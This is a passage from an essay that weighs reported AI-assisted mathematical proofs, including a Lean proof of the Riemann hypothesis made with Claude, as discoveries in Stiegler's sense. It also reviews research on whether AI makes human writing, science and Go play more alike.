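which mathematicians extend to nearly all complex numbers s. Wherever ζ(s) equals zero, the count of primes gets a kind of wave, and the real part of s determines how fast the wave grows. Riemann suspected that, apart from some harmless zeros at negative even numbers, every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. If so, the error for primes up to x can never exceed √x ln x / 8π once x is above a few thousand. For a billion, that is about 26,000.

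On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and of a more general version, found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, released without an ordinary paper. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) notes that this is probably more Lean than people had ever written.

Part of the idea comes from the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who found a way to count solutions to equations in finite number systems. He constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at each solution, there are at most 100 solutions. This argument proves a version of the Riemann hypothesis for those systems. It doesn't carry over directly to ordinary whole numbers, because repeated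 zeros depend on derivatives and whole numbers have none. The new proof replaces the repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", which are ways of turning one highly symmetrical function into another.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the rest of the proof into three steps. First, the chain, which has about √x links, limits the size of certain sums over the primes to roughly x^0.5 on long stretches of numbers. Second, a zero with a real part of 0.6, for example, would make such a sum swing by about x^0.6, which exceeds that limit when x is large enough, so no zero has a real part greater than 1/2. Third, zeros come in pairs that mirror each other around 1/2, so none has a real part less than 1/2 either.

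Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since student days, chose to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, and steered Claude toward the right counterpart for the primes. Claude then suggested the length of the chain and did most of the technical work, some of it in areas Alpöge knew little about. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Alpöge's summary: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". We can't cleanly separate the two contributions.

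The checking, by contrast, was unusually clean. A Lean proof can mislead if it proves a slightly different statement, adds an extra assumption or relies on a bug in the checker. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) describes tests for each of these problems. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker also accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland 2026) reports the same results from separate runs at MIT. The Lean community certified the proof within a day.

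As far as mathematicians can yet tell, the Riemann proof needed no new kind of mathematics. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador compares it to the way Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, by searching further than a person could. Zador, who is not a mathematician, sorted the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields with Claude's help. The Riemann proof drew on the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined two different fields.

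But a blind search could not have found this proof. With only two options at each of 100 steps, there are already about 10³⁰ paths, and this proof has far more than 100 steps. Claude must have had some way to choose which paths were worth trying, and in a mathematician we would call that having ideas. Zador also recalls Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, saying in March 2026 that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas. The proof uses a chain of theta lifts in place of repeated zeros, which looks like a new connection.

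Much of the proof's length was unnecessary. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 300,000 lines and a compact edition of 76,000. Since the proof shrank by a factor of more than fifty within a week, its original length is a poor measure of how much searching the theorem required.

### Two conjectures and a record

A four-dimensional sphere is the surface of a ball in five-dimensional space. The smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions said that if a space's points can be paired with this sphere's continuously, without tearing, they can also be paired smoothly, without creases. In six papers dated 4 December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing "exotic" spheres, for which every continuous pairing has a crease somewhere. GeekRadar reports in "OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges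 on one sphere" (December 2026) that the main result is proved in Lean.

Many topologists had suspected that the conjecture was false, so the answer itself was not a great surprise. John Milnor had found exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, and topologists had several candidates in four dimensions, though some of these turned out to be ordinary spheres. In 2010, Michael Freedman and three colleagues used a computer to test some candidates, without success. The difficult part was proving that a particular sphere is exotic, and topologists have had only days to study how the model did it.

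For some carefully structured problems, a quantum computer needs exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made in 2009, is that this can't happen on most inputs for yes-or-no questions about random data. If a quantum computer reads T bits, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the bits, of degree at most 2T. They also conjectured that any such polynomial that varies noticeably must contain at least one influential bit, meaning that flipping it changes the result noticeably on average. An ordinary computer could then read that bit, substitute its value, and repeat with the next influential bit. After a number of reads that is only a fixed power of T, the answer would hardly depend on the remaining bits.

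Physical Superintelligence, a startup, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November 2026. "AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups" (The Quantum Insider, November 2026) reports that the startup's research system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed verification in Lean, and Aaronson writes in "Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!" (November 2026) that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

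The recent records for elliptic curves, by contrast, closely fit Stiegler's picture of calculation, because they came from applying an established method faster. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and the question is which fractions solve it. One solution is x = 3, y = 5. The tangent to the curve at that point meets the curve again at another solution, x = 1.29, y = 0.383, and repeating the process gives infinitely many. The rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate solutions in this way, and this curve has rank 1. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32. "Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits" (Quanta Magazine, November 2026) explains that the searches relied on a technique Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody yet knows whether ranks have an upper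 limit, and finding one more large example doesn't settle that.

### Applying the four marks

The table below applies the four marks of a bifurcation to these results.

| Result | Unexpected beforehand | Not on the experts' list | Taken up by others | Opens further work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Yes | No, experts had tried the approach | Yes | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | The proof, yes; the answer, no | Probably | It has begun | Probably |
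| Exotic four-dimensional spheres | Only partly | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | The proof, partly; the answer, no | Not clear | It has begun | Too early to judge |
| Elliptic-curve ranks | No | No | As records to beat | Not much so far |

Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the first mark is easy to underrate here because nearly everyone believed the hypothesis. Zador recounts that, five weeks before the proof appeared, Tao said on a podcast that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and guessed that people and AIs together might make further progress around 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035.

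The fourth mark also needs care. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that hundreds of theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". The proof confirms all of them at once, which is a huge consequence, but mathematicians had already done that work. If the proof opens new work, it will be through the chain of theta lifts, once people see what else such chains can do. The case for the 3SUM result is stronger so far. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list questions that hardly made sense while researchers believed the hypotheses, such as what the true exponents are and which assumptions should replace the old ones. Reductions designed to prove problems hard have become methods for solving them, so their efficiency now matters.

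No result in the table clearly has all four marks and was also produced without human guidance. The 3SUM algorithm was found without human input, but it falls short on the second mark. The Riemann proof may well have all four, but a mathematician chose its central idea. A defender of Stiegler can therefore still demand a result that meets both conditions.

However, anyone who says that Claude's 3SUM algorithm wasn't exceptional because experts had already listed the approach has to say the same of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one of the most admired achievements of the last century. When Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, experts had known since 1986 that it would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, but most thought that conjecture was out of reach. His proof therefore does no better than Claude's algorithm on the second mark.

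### Outside mathematics

There is much less evidence from experimental science, where exposing a wrong idea can take months in a laboratory. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, clearly has the third and fourth marks, because biologists around the world use its predictions and two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But researchers had known for decades what a solution to that problem would look like.

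Halicin is a better example of an unexpected find. In 2020 a team at MIT trained a neural network on about 2,300 molecules that they had tested on bacteria, then used it to rate thousands of others. The network picked out halicin, which other researchers had once studied as a diabetes drug. Halicin's structure was unlike that of ordinary antibiotics, yet it killed many drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory and cured infected mice. Still, the team had decided what to look for and supplied the list of molecules.

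A 2025 test of Google's "AI co-scientist", a research system built on language models, came closer to a new hypothesis. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had found, but not yet published, that certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria by borrowing tails from different viruses. Within two days, the system ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses. Penadés later said that the parts of this explanation had already been published separately and that the system had put them together. The result is impressive, but it is the kind of recombination that the second mark excludes.

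Theoretical physics is closer to mathematics, and results have started to appear there. In August 2026, a physicist joked that AI would count only once it reached the physicist's own field, then reported in September that it had (4gravitons, 2026, *It Got to My Field*). This is limited evidence because it is a report from only one field.

In literature and art, the available studies mostly don't measure whether a model has produced a bifurcation. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, asked ordinary readers to tell poems by well-known poets from ChatGPT's imitations of them. The readers were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and tended to like the imitations more. This is evidence that a model can please people who don't read much poetry. A bifurcation in poetry would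 be a poem that changed how other poets write, and an imitation of Emily Dickinson is unlikely to do that. It is hard to name a generated poem or painting that has influenced artists as much as AlphaGo's games influenced Go players. That could change quickly, or the influence could become visible only after a generation, but for now Stiegler's claim holds up much better in the arts than in mathematics.

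### Whose discoveries are they?

People chose some of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been famous for more than a century before Alpöge turned to it. But human mathematicians also work on problems that somebody else posed, and nobody thinks less of them for it. Some of the models' results also weren't what people had asked for. The 3SUM algorithm came out of an assignment in cryptography, and Anthropic describes an earlier result about the zeta function as an unintended byproduct of asking Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to prove it, but found a different result and offered to write it up.

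These detours show that a machine can find things that the person who set the task wasn't looking for. They don't amount to choosing an aim in Stiegler's sense, because the model was exploring within a task that somebody had set, and a person then decided that the results were worth publishing. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites Quanta's report that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Human guidance varies a great deal, and the cases where it was nearly absent don't support the strong claim.

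Vassilevska Williams objects that Claude could succeed only because of what the research community had already written. This is surely right. People spent many years building the reductions that carry Claude's matrix method over to 3SUM, and Claude would have had no method to modify without Coppersmith and Schönhage. But the history of the 3SUM result closely fits Stiegler's own account, in which new ideas release tensions built up in earlier records. A community had accumulated an approach, a set of failed attempts and an old identity that nobody had tried with it, and then a calculation connected them. Mathematicians also learn from human work, so if the objection excluded the machine, it would exclude them too. It does give a good reason to doubt that models could have managed without the mathematicians.

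Mathematics is also a special case because a computer can check proofs. A model can fail a million times without harm if a program reliably rejects the failures, and the proofs that pass are beyond dispute. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to carry over to "anything you can definitely test". But much of what Stiegler counted as thinking has no definite test; no program can certify that a new institution is just, or that a way of playing the saxophone is worth imitating. This difference probably explains why the discoveries so far are concentrated in mathematics and computer science, and it is a strong reason not to extrapolate from theorems to everything else.

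It doesn't save the strong claim, however, because that claim had no exception for subjects with a proof checker. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. Lean could have verified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis at any time in the previous few years, but nobody had found one.

### Proofs without understanding

The objection closest to Stiegler's own thinking is that a result nobody understands isn't yet knowledge. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. A logical proof is a series of steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives people ideas that they can grasp, pass on and use elsewhere. Logical proofs used to be intelligible too, because nobody could write an enormously complicated one without ideas to guide them. Now a proof can be logical without being intelligible. They were writing about an OpenAI proof from September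 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down. They call the proof an answer and not a solution, and compare it to 42, the meaning of life according to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

That proof came with a written version, but Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so the computer's check of the Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the written one is correct. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. People could read this one, and within hours some of them had used AI models to help find and report problems in it.

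People are only beginning to understand the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at about 60,000 pages. McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of several models, but the central inequality still rests on thirteen statements that the guide doesn't prove. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three results announced that day by how well people had digested them, and the Riemann proof came last. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) overturns another basic assumption about which problems are hard. Lean has checked its proof, but the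 site that hosts it labels human understanding as "some parts".

If knowledge requires a community that has absorbed it, these results aren't yet knowledge in Stiegler's sense. But this objection is weaker than it looks, because it describes a stage that results can pass through, as Mendel's paper did over a much longer time. Experts already understand the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, and anyone with the right training can read the 3SUM paper. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne talk about the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved, with a lot of help from AI, that several equations for fluids can break down under a smooth outside force. Tao (2026) mentioned that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas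 over the phone. Once people can explain ideas to each other like this, the ideas have entered the circuit that Stiegler describes, wherever they came from.

Tao (2026) raises a worry that counts more in Stiegler's favour. In a post on 3 September, shortly before OpenAI's announcement, he observed that engineers already simulate fluids well enough, so solving the Navier–Stokes problem would change little in practice. The problem was valuable because people would have to develop new ideas to solve it. A solution that came mostly from AI might settle the question but spoil it as a source of further advances. In that case, a machine's discovery could have the first three marks and remove the chance of the fourth. A list of theorems wouldn't show the loss, because nobody would have developed the missing ideas.

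Whether this happens depends largely on what mathematicians do next. After another recent result ruled out Siegel zeros, a troublesome kind of zero, Tao (2026), in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, invited readers to explore the arguments behind it with AI, as an aid to human understanding and not a substitute for it. Tao also wants mathematicians to give less credit for proving something first and more for finding a theorem's "right proof rather than its first proof", as McBurnett quotes him. Prizes can also encourage mathematicians to understand proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, called Alpöge's result historic but is withholding the money for now. The institute's rules require that mathematicians also understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann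 proof is historic* (2026).

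## Does the use of AI make human work more alike?

Whatever machines discover, Stiegler's social claim predicts that people who let calculation guide them will produce more similar work, even where each piece is better than its maker could have produced alone. Alombert applied this prediction to language models in 2025. She argues that people draw on their own memories and imagination when they write, and since no two people have lived the same life, each has a recognizable voice. A language model replaces that voice with the most probable expressions, and singular ones drop out because they are too rare in the data. She expects language to become still more uniform as later models learn from text that earlier ones wrote.

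Her argument contains two predictions that researchers have tested separately. One is that people who use a model will write more alike. The other is that models trained on the output of models will lose whatever is rare.

### Better stories, more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, a third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had had help. They rated stories by writers with access to five ideas 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories by writers who worked alone. Usefulness included whether a publisher might want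 a book based on the story. Writers who had scored low on a creativity test gained the most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser measured variety by having a program turn each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. On this scale multiplied by 100, access to one idea raised a story's similarity to the average of the other stories in its group by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72 points. The often-quoted increases of 10.7% and 8.9% are these changes as shares of the 8.1-point range that the unassisted stories covered. The scores themselves were around 90, so they rose by less than 1%. That percentage understates the effect, because almost any two short stories in English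 score high on this scale. The shift was about half a standard deviation of the ordinary spread between stories.

The assisted stories had also moved toward the model's ideas, which may help explain why they were more alike. Everyone who wrote on a given topic got ideas from the same prompt. In *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, Wan and Kalman (2025) sent GPT-4 one of those prompts 30 times and got plots with an average similarity of 91.0. They then invented ten personas, such as Carlos, a comedy lover from the Caribbean, and had a newer model write 30 plots as each persona. Plots by different personas had an average similarity of 82.9. When people could draw on this pool of plots, the assisted stories were no more alike than the unassisted ones.

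That experiment produced only 97 stories, too few to rule out a modest effect, and no group received the uniform ideas for comparison. The personas may also not be the only reason the plots varied, because each persona's plots came from a single request for 31 ideas, and a model is less likely to repeat ideas already listed in its response. Still, the result suggests that much of the similarity comes from giving everyone the same kind of suggestion, and that a model can help writers without making their work more alike.

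*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combines 28 studies with 8,214 participants and reports each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. People working with AI produced more creative work than people without it (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86). AI working alone was about as creative as people (g = −0.05). The effect on diversity is by far the largest of the three but also the least certain, because only a minority of the studies measured it.

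The size of the effect varies widely between tasks. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that ideas generated with GPT-3 or GPT-4 were more alike than human ideas in all five datasets it examined, with differences from 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations. Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in a large experiment, described in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. They asked more than 800 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, sometimes mixed with ChatGPT's. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas became more diverse as a group, though individually no more creative. In that experiment ChatGPT's ideas were added to those of other participants, whereas in Doshi and Hauser's the model was the only outside source.

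Most of these experiments last a single sitting and use one model. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly criticizes existing studies for covering only a few fixed combinations of models, tasks and users. The experiments show that a shared source of suggestions can make people's work more alike, but not how much more alike a country's novels or business plans have become.

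### Twenty-five models and one river

People who use different models may still get similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests taken from real conversations. In 79% of cases, answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river. Two models from the same Chinese company wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in different countries, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in an advertisement for phone cases.

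For comparison, Jiang and colleagues mention that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but they say this isn't a matched baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format whoever writes them. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed some of the original answers and picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Answers in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so they do show some convergence, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggested.

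The river is also a poor example because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps doing it may be representing human habits accurately. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 90% of the original answers they could examine, and in 80% of answers from 15 newer models. Nobody knows how often people would use it in their answers. The researchers tried to find out in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the answers their participants sent in.

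Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, had ten models write stories from prompts that amateur writers had already used on a Reddit forum. Human judges and three automatic methods compared the plots. The models' stories were consistently more like one another than the human stories were. The most advanced models tended toward a generic plot that resembled many individual human stories, so a reader who saw only one such story might notice nothing wrong.

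Not every test finds that AI writing converges. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) had models continue a story from various points, and most produced varied continuations. The exceptions included Gemini 3 Flash, whose continuations converged strongly by the third paragraph in 70% of cases. Even a model that varies the next scene may keep to a familiar kind of plot.

### The taste for the typical

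Much of the loss of singular expressions, which Alombert blames on probability itself, happens when companies train a model on people's ratings. Before that stage, the model is called a base model. It gives an unusual phrase roughly the share it had in the training data, and drawing at random will produce the phrase now and then. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on the variety of models' output, reports that essays people wrote with rating-trained models were less diverse in content than essays written with base models. According to *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, who made that finding, traced the loss to the text the model contributed.

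Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, think the raters' own taste is a major cause, because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read. They checked this on 6,874 pairs of answers in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. The raters still tended to score an answer as more helpful if a base model found it more probable. In the standard theory of this training, such a preference changes the model's probabilities as follows:

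new probability of y ∝ p(y)^γ · exp(r(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

p(y) is the base model's probability of giving answer y, and r(y) is how good the answer really is. α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. If several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on p(y)^γ. Any α above zero makes γ greater than 1, which favours the answers that were already likely.

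Suppose a base model produces three equally good jokes about coffee 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Two people who each ask for one will get the same joke 38% of the time. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and training squares the probabilities and rescales them to 66%, 24% and 11%, so the two people get the same joke half the time. With γ at 5, the first joke comes up 92% of the time and the chance of a match is 85%. This happens even though nobody involved wanted people to hear the same joke and each rater only slightly preferred the familiar one.

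Rating-trained models therefore narrow language much as Alombert says, but the cause is partly human approval. The network that stands in for the raters can narrow it further. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several answers to the same requests, and found that such networks agreed less well with people when the answers were similarly good. A network that scores one of two equally popular answers far above the other will teach the model to prefer it for no good reason. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the markers separating a user's turns from the model's in a chat also reduce variety, and that a high temperature doesn't restore it.

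### Getting the variety back

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, which they call "verbalized sampling". For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of asking for one joke. The most typical reply is then a range of jokes rather than a single stereotyped one, and that range is closer to what the model learned before people rated its answers. In creative writing, this method made the results 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When asked directly to name an American state, models kept giving California or Texas. With verbalized sampling, they named states in about the same proportions as a large collection of web text.

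Asking for a list gets a model past the answer it gives most often, and the probabilities may matter less. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), simply asking for all possible answers worked about as well as asking for answers with probabilities, or better. On simple questions with many correct answers, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 93% of the correct ones without probabilities and 87% with them. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%.

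Other methods have had mixed success. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. Neither a higher temperature nor instructions about what to avoid helped much with Thennal D K and Hatzel's stories. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) changes the model's internal numbers. On a test that asks for words as unrelated as possible, models from three different families often chose "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone", and six models drew a quarter of their words from their ten most frequent choices. The method cut that share by about ten percentage points.

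Developers have their own reason to want variety. *PRISM* (2026) notes that a model which keeps sampling the same solutions rarely finds a better one, so reinforcement learning has few better solutions to reward. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several training methods that reward rare, high-quality answers. A company that wants its models to solve hard problems therefore has to counteract some of the loss of variety caused by training on human approval. But users see this variety only if they ask for it or the company makes it the default, and a thousand people who each receive five jokes may still all choose the most familiar one.

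### When models learn from models

Alombert's second prediction is that generated text will make later models more uniform. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, gave this process its usual name, model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated these steps. The models first lost the rare cases in the tails of the distribution, and later their output no longer resembled the original data. The ninth model, given a passage about medieval church architecture, produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

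Even a good model can lose rare cases, as the earlier example of a one-in-a-thousand word showed. The table extends that example over many rounds, starting from 1,000 original sentences. Each model learns the frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new sentences, and the next model learns only from those. The figures give the chance that an unusual turn of phrase has disappeared for good.

| Sentences with the phrase at the start | Lost after 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
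|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 39% | 60% | 76% |
| 10 in 1,000 | less than 0.01% | 4% | 18% | 40% |

Chance alone does this, but a preference for typical wording does it much faster. Suppose the phrase appears in ten of 1,000 sentences, the rest use the ordinary wording, and training squares the two shares, as in the example of the jokes. The phrase falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 in a single round, so the next 1,000 sentences will probably not contain it.

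The results in the table depend on discarding the old sentences. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding each new batch to a growing collection that still includes the original data. They calculated how the error grows in linear regression, a simple statistical model. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the error after ten rounds is ten times the error after one. If the data accumulates, the new batch in round i makes up only 1/i of the collection and adds 1/i² as much squared error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total stays below about 1.64 times the first round's error, however many rounds follow. They saw the same contrast in experiments with language models, molecules and images. Shumailov and colleagues had also found only minor damage when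 they kept a tenth of the original data.

If the 1,000 original sentences stay in the collection, the unusual phrase can't disappear from it, but it can become hard to find. With bad luck, it is in only 1 of 11,000 sentences after ten rounds, and a model that learned this share would use it in only about one in eleven of its next batches of 1,000. An archive can therefore preserve a phrase that readers of new text hardly ever meet. In Stiegler's terms, the phrase survives as a tertiary retention, but somebody has to go back to the archive and read it.

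The reply to Shumailov has limits. In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues proved for simplified models that if a fixed share of the training data is synthetic and of lower quality, adding more of the same mixture eventually stops helping. Developers can avoid this by filtering the data, and in mathematics or programming they can keep only the generated answers that pass a test. The general breakdown that many people feared hasn't happened. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, although the web now contains far more generated text and developers deliberately train on some of it. This doesn't settle Alombert's question, because a model can get better at proofs and programs while unusual turns of phrase slowly become rarer, a loss that ordinary tests of ability wouldn't detect.

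### What scientists choose to study

The largest study of variety in actual work concerns science. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. A language model trained for the purpose identified about 311,000 papers that used AI, most of them with methods older than today's chatbots. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.4 years sooner.

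Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding to measure the range of topics. They then measured the distance from the centre of each batch of papers to the farthest paper in it. This distance was typically 4.63% shorter for papers that used AI. The measure is sensitive to the exceptions that Stiegler cared about because it depends on the farthest paper. The contraction appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another, which Hao and colleagues read as a sign that researchers were crowding around popular problems without forming new fields.

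Hao and colleagues write in their abstract that AI "shrinks" the range of topics, but their study compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so they can't have narrowed science as a whole by 4.63%. Some of the similarity among AI papers may also come from shared vocabulary, since an abstract about skin cancer and one about asteroids become more alike if both mention a neural network. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. They also found that the papers citing a given AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those citing a non-AI paper. The amount of data available on a topic best predicted whether scientists used AI to study it, which would explain the crowding even if the calculations themselves don't tend toward the average.

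AlphaFold provides a natural test of that explanation because it suddenly supplied data where there had been none. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), Hill and Stein studied what biologists did after gaining access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures in July 2021. Basic research on proteins without a known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had one. AlphaFold had drawn researchers toward neglected proteins, though Hill and Stein found no sign yet that early drug development had followed. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also links the use of AI to greater novelty in individual papers, especially where researchers adapt the methods to their own field. This and Hao's result could both be true, since thousands of papers can each contain something new while staying close to the same few problems.

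### Go after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have lived with superhuman programs for longer than people in most other professions. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They estimated the quality of each move by using a strong program to compare the chance of winning after it with the chance after the program's own choice. The quality of human play had hardly changed for decades, but it rose soon after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. Players also departed more often from sequences in earlier recorded games, and these new moves were better than the new moves played before AlphaGo's win.

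This is the opposite of what one would expect from Stiegler's social claim, at least on a simple reading. The professionals could have copied the program and become more predictable. Copying alone can't explain a lasting rise in novelty, because a sequence of moves that a hundred players copy is new only the first time. Seeing AlphaGo win with moves that teachers had discouraged probably made players more willing to question what they had learned.

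But players can depart from past play and still play like one another. Many professionals now memorize the openings that programs recommend, such as an early invasion of the corner that used to look like a beginner's mistake. Spectators and some players complain that games open alike and that personal styles are harder to recognize in the opening. Shin and colleagues' measures of quality and novelty don't test this complaint. A generation could abandon the old openings, adopt the same new ones, and then diverge in the middle of the game, where there are far too many positions to memorize.

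Go players use AI differently from the writers in Doshi and Hauser's study. A professional studies with a program at home, then must play tournaments without it, against an opponent who has studied the same recommendations and is looking for a weakness in them. The rules also determine the winner, so a strange move that works helps a player more than a familiar one that loses. Writers have no such rules, so unusual work can fail if their readers prefer the familiar.

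### What decides the direction

Doshi and Hauser compare their result to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by accepting AI's help while everyone bears the loss of variety. In a University of Exeter summary of the study, they warn that writers who learn that their assisted stories score higher have an incentive to use AI more, which could further reduce collective novelty. Scientists face a similar choice if using AI brings more citations. *The Thrill of Surprise*, a University of Chicago page about Hao's study, argues that such local incentives will keep pushing researchers to improve on what they already know unless someone intervenes.

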